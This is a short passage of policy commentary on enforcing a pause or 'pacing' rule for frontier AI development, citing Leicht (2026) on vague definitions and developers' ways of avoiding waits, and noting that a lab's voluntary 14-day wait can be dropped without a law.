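Enforcement may be harder. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing AI means or how to make it work. Someone would have to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable, and a developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Inspectors would also have to distinguish research on future models from ordinary programming, though the same staff may do both with the same agents.

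Without a law, each laboratory decides how long to wait. Anthropic would do more if its competitors had to do the same, but for now it can shorten or drop its 14-day wait at any time, just as a retailer can drop an approval step.
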